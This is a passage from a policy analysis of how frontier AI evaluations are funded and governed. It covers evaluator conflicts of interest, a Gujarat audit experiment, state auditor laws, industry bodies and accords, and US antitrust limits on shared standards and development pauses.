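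Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. Their statements are partly compatible, since an employee may regard a disclosure as cooperation with an evaluator while the company regards it as a leak. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce the risk of such disagreements. Without one, cautious employees will probably say less than the company would allow, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

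### Who chooses and pays

The evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two amounts are not strictly comparable, but METR can clearly do much more than before without developers' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

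Other evaluators do take money from developers. In 2025, OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

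A promise not to tie payment to the results does not remove the problem, because the developer can still choose another evaluator next time. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 10 to 60 per cent. Reporting honestly would then cost the evaluator $500,000 on average. If someone rechecks one report in five and always catches a false one, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $2.5 million to make honesty more profitable. If the developer has no say in who evaluates it next year, an honest report costs the evaluator nothing, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

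Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Many industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on an experiment with 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed the rules for the rest:

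- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

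This is strong evidence that the old way of hiring auditors corrupted their reports, because the researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random. It does not show which change mattered most, since they introduced most of the changes together. The results may also not apply well to AI. A technician can remeasure the particles in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had many auditors, whereas only a few organisations can investigate a leading AI company, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three.

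Central payment and repeat checks would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and someone other than the tested company could decide how to spend it. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests. Both evaluators would need access to the same model, which companies may resist because every additional evaluator could leak their secrets.

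### State laws on AI auditors

Governments could require such arrangements, and some US states have begun to legislate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC. One creates a state registry of AI auditors. The other sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. In the model that the policy non-profit Fathom developed, the government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar schemes, and Illinois has its own audit law.

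Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, described to CNBC the danger that evaluators that depend on a few large laboratories for income may approve whatever they are shown. Licences address this danger by giving evaluators a reason to be careful even when they fear losing a client, since careless work could lose them their licence. A registry alone does less. It can help outsiders find out who an auditor is, but a registered auditor may still depend on the company it has just examined for its next contract.

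## Industry bodies, signed accords and competition law

Since 2023, AI developers have tried to write common rules for evaluation through an industry association, a planned self-regulator, an accord with the White House and an international declaration. As of early December 2026, none of the four could force a company to run a particular test. US competition law also treats agreements among developers to slow AI development much more harshly than agreements about testing.

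### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in July 2023, shortly after the White House published its voluntary commitments, as Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* recounts. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership: a company must be able to develop frontier models (the most capable ones) or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The first condition rules out independent evaluators and probably most small developers.

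The board has one person from each of the six companies. The annual report mentions no voting rule or penalties, and most of what the Forum publishes is optional guidance for members. The Forum's four workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies' own systems, and the frameworks in which companies set out their safety rules.

In December 2024, a Forum paper classified biological safety tests by subject and method. In March 2025, another proposed three levels of disclosure for their results, with some information made public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept inside the company. A paper from May 2025 describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards. This goes further than the guidance from the government institutes' network, which does not cover what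 should follow from a score, but the word "may" still leaves the decision to each company.

The Forum has probably done more for common tests by paying outsiders to write them. Its founders and several philanthropists set up a $12 million fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The fund paid SecureBio to build a 322-question test of whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research, with many questions using photographs or microscope images. It also paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Developers may accept an outsider's test more easily than a rival's, although nothing obliges them to use either.

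In March 2025, the members also signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities. The annual report does not explain how the other members would find out if a company withheld a discovery. A company that finds a dangerous capability before release has some reason to withhold it, because sharing it would also show rivals how far the company has progressed.

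### A self-regulator on the FINRA model

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning began as a proposal for something closer to a regulator. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. The Straits Times reported that he wanted the industry to provide most of its funding, so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. The three companies have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

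In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the US government was considering something similar, an independent regulator with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that companies and officials might soon agree on one. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, and the companies went ahead without government oversight.

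Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned joint safety body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that it would turn the companies' existing promises into specific, testable criteria. In September, the companies had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or only write the standards. They had approached possible chief executives, including Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI. Nobody has published its voting rule or explained how it would punish a member.

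The authority does not appear to have started work. One news aggregator has described it as already launched, but the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reports that the companies hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

FINRA, the model for the plan, has powers that three companies cannot create by agreement. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most changes to its rules. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a court. An expelled broker generally has to stop dealing with the public, but a developer that left the planned authority could go on selling its models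 and would lose only the value customers placed on its membership.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can do without almost any one of them. Suppose the planned authority costs $150 million a year and its three founders share the cost equally. If one leaves, each of the others pays $75 million instead of $50 million. Any founder that disliked a proposed test could threaten to leave, and the others would have to take the threat seriously. More members, or a levy that companies pay even after they leave, would weaken such threats.

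Drawing on the history of financial regulation, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. That part seems to include writing technical standards but not deciding how much danger the public should accept.

### The White House accord

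On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Nvidia is the odd one out, since it is mainly a chip maker. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems;
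- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord has no voting rule for those meetings and does not oblige any company to adopt what the others prefer.

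Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It creates no penalties and no certificate, and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not specify what an auditor must test, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests.

The government might still be able to act against a company that breaks its commitments, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can pursue companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* therefore describes the accord as self-regulation with some means of enforcement. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but could easily check whether it had hired an auditor.

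The deadlines that followed were therefore an improvement. On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
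| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by that date, which is weaker than a promise. The schedule is also awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. They could use that month to learn how a company works, but could not yet check it against finished standards. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

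*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline to hire auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic had already brought in outside evaluators by November and may be able to count them toward the requirement. A company starting from nothing has only four weeks to find an auditor who understands its models, which is very little time. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute likes this because it avoids government licensing, but it creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing.

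### The Paris call

In November 2026, ten AI companies and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and to "develop and adhere to common technical standards".

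As worded, this last promise is stronger than the accord's, because the White House signatories agreed to hold meetings and develop standards, while the signatories in Paris also agreed to follow them. However, the standards do not exist yet, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company such as Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models, also could not keep the promise to shut systems down when other people are running the copies.

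The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the call, but they still can. Google is one of the three companies in the planned standards authority, and unless it signs, it would have no duty to follow a standard that came out of Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI might then try to get the authority to adopt the same standard, or they might have to follow two different ones.

### The four arrangements compared

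| | Members | How it decides | What members promise | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Board with one person per company; no voting rule in its annual report | To share certain safety information; its guidance on tests is optional | No procedure in its annual report |
| Planned standards authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not public | Nothing yet; standards on tests, incidents and auditors are planned | Perhaps through certified auditors |
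| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Regular meetings without a voting rule | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Through the company's own team, auditor and board |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies, but not Google, Meta, the US or China | Unclear | Some independent testing, warnings, shutdowns and common technical standards | Unclear |

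Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four rows, so they have more influence over the common standards than any other developer, and more opportunity to move a dispute they are losing to another body. None of the four has published a rule for settling disagreements between members, so the voting problems that Arrow and others studied have not yet come up. They would if the authority's founders disagreed about which of two tests it should choose.

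### Agreeing on a test and agreeing to slow down

Some people want developers to agree on more than tests. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research can catch up. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, describes the three steps he proposes. The first is to put independent evaluators inside each company, which a company can do alone. The second would have companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. The third would extend coordination to other countries, with inspections to verify it.

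The second step could be checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to show that it met agreed safety requirements before developing it further or releasing it. Amodei also suggested possible limits on the computing power companies use for training, how they conduct training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Such limits may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning that evidence of good effects is no defense. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

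An agreement to run the same test usually does well under the rule of reason. If three developers all run a coding benchmark with one harness, buyers can compare the models more easily, and each company still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. An agreement to wait six months before the next release takes away their freedom to decide when to release. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow down as a restriction of output, and that a good safety reason would probably not save it if the court classed it as a naked restraint.

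The game with two developers shows why judges are suspicious. Each developer got 4 points if both held back unsafe models and 2 if neither did. The extra 2 points could come from avoided accidents, or from customers who keep paying for an old model because no rival has released a better one, which is the harm competition law exists to prevent. The table does not show which, and outsiders would see the same pact and the same rise in profits in either case.

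A company also cannot defend such a pact by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In the 1970s, an association of US engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Amodei's case for slowing down is similar in that he thinks a race between developers makes their products less safe.

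Between a shared test and a shared pause, the legal risk rises by degrees. This is a rough guide:

| What the developers agree on | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks and the harness | Buyers can compare models more easily | Low |
| A certificate for models that pass | Buyers may avoid models without one | Moderate, and higher if the test is biased against rivals |
| No release until a model passes | Some models come out later or not at all | High, though a court might accept a delay no longer than the test needs |
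| A cap on training or a fixed pause | Every company produces less or later | Very high |

Developers can therefore agree fairly safely on what to measure and how to run the test. It is riskier to agree on the third part of a standard, what a company must do in response to the result. To reduce this risk, Holland & Knight suggests that companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. This protects the companies because it omits any commitment to decide together whether to slow down.

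Conditional commitments could also raise competition concerns, because a company that publicly offers to hold back its models if its rivals do the same could appear to be proposing an illegal agreement. In 2006, the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over an investor call in which its chief executive set out terms for ending a price war. Promises to adopt stronger safeguards if others do, such as Anthropic's, are further from the core of competition law because they concern safety measures rather than prices, though a promise to stop training would be closer.

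### What US statutes protect

Congress has given some protection to companies that work together on research and standards. A 1984 law on joint research, extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason. Anyone who wins a private suit under US competition law can normally recover three times their loss, but if the members of a venture notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, they owe only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs.

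The law would cover developers who jointly built a new safety test. It would probably not cover an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets. Holland & Knight therefore thinks the law only partly protects agreements to slow down.

In 2004, Congress extended the same treatment to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance the interests involved, give participants due process and a right of appeal, and work by consensus. A working group of three companies does not obviously meet these conditions. The planned authority might qualify if it admitted smaller developers and let them appeal. Even then, the law would protect only the organisation, not the companies taking part, so a rival could still sue Google or OpenAI for triple damages.

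Informal government approval does not protect companies from competition law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep its price from falling and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Trump's signature on the accord likewise gives the signatories no exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop a customer or a state from suing.

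Government supervision can protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. A body like FINRA can sometimes use this argument. The planned authority gave up any similar argument when it went ahead without government oversight.

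The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, offers another route. The President can allow companies to make voluntary agreements that national defence requires, and those who follow an approved agreement have a defence against competition suits. The government has to supervise the work, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used this procedure to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The government might be able to use it for AI, but an administration that has promised not to slow the industry seems unlikely to try.

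### Packing a standards committee

Competition law also limits what companies can do inside a standards body. The leading case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved only steel tubes for tall buildings. Indian Head made plastic ones, which were cheaper to install, and asked the association to approve them.

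An expert panel of the association accepted the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic tubes. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head complained to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had got round the rules but had not broken them.

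A jury found that the steel companies had unreasonably restrained trade and set Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. US companies may lobby the government for laws that harm their competitors, and Allied Tube argued that this immunity protected it because it was trying to influence the many governments that copied the code. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that the immunity does not protect a company that has an economic interest and helps set a private association's standard in this way.

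Some scientific evidence supported the steel companies' safety argument that plastic tubes might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The Court accepted that Allied could argue from such evidence before the association as forcefully as it liked, but not that it could fill the meeting with voters who shared its interest in keeping a competitor out.

An AI standards body could easily face the same problem. For example, a large company could enrol four affiliates to vote against a cheaper safety test that smaller developers can afford. Under *Allied Tube*, the company might have to pay damages, but the law will cover only the clearest cases and a lawsuit takes years. Good voting rules would protect the body better. It could count affiliates as one voter and let new members vote only after a waiting period.

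The case is also relevant to the accord, whose signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its measures into law. They are free to ask Congress to do this, but if they first write a private standard that keeps their competitors out, hoping Congress will copy it does not excuse how they wrote it.

Biased testing can break competition law even when no one has packed the vote on a standard. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company claimed that a gas industry association had twice denied its heater a seal of approval after tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A body that certifies AI models would be at less legal risk if it published its criteria and could show that it applied them equally to its founders and everyone else.

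### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and in a footnote he mentions government mediation or a waiver of competition law. OpenAI has said that no waiver is needed. Sam Altman has said that the leading developers must set up a standards body even if the government does not back one, according to etnet.

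Both companies may be right about different things. Developers almost certainly don't need a waiver to agree on a benchmark, a harness or a way to report incidents, but they probably need one to agree on a training limit or a fixed pause. The second half of Amodei's proposal therefore depends on Congress or a formal government procedure, while the planned standards authority could do most of its announced work without either. The authority would face more legal risk if it required its members to hold back every model that failed a test.

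*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. A broad exemption could do harm because it would let a few companies discuss release dates and computing budgets in private, and the public would have to trust them not to discuss prices. A narrow one could cover a named kind of test, require an official at every meeting and expire after a few years. That would remove much of the danger, but it would take longer to negotiate and might still allow companies to delay products for their own benefit.

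Other critics object to the standards themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but questions who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which commits it to common technical standards. This is consistent with his complaint, since the call was open to Cohere, while the planned authority's working group had only three companies.

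AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, applies the same objection to the White House accord. It argues that the accord asks almost nothing new of the signatories, which already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to build all of this from scratch. The newsletter adds that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces competition law, has described the large companies' safety campaign as a moat, meaning that the cost of compliance would keep competitors out.

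Evaluation costs can weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If an audit and an internal team cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. A law could reduce the burden on smaller companies by covering only developers of the most capable models, most of whom already spend far more than $20 million on training. It could also set up a common fund to pay for smaller companies' tests. California's law on frontier AI places its main duties on large developers.

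A rule can help incumbents and still be necessary. The steel companies had a commercial motive, but they also had a real point about fumes. The large AI companies could likewise have both a commercial motive and a valid concern, and their critics may be competitors with motives of their own. It would be more useful to examine how a particular test affects companies that did not write it than to examine motives. If a small developer can take the test at reasonable cost, pass it with a safe model, and appeal the result to someone other than its rivals, the incumbents gain little from the test beyond any safety it provides.

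Congress could settle part of the dispute by writing the duties into law, because companies would then not need an agreement with their competitors. Tam reports in *United States* that several proposals from both parties would require independent audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations, but that none had become law by late November 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Legal duties like these remove much of the risk under the Sherman Act, but someone still has to decide what the auditors test, and the companies with the most expertise will want to help.
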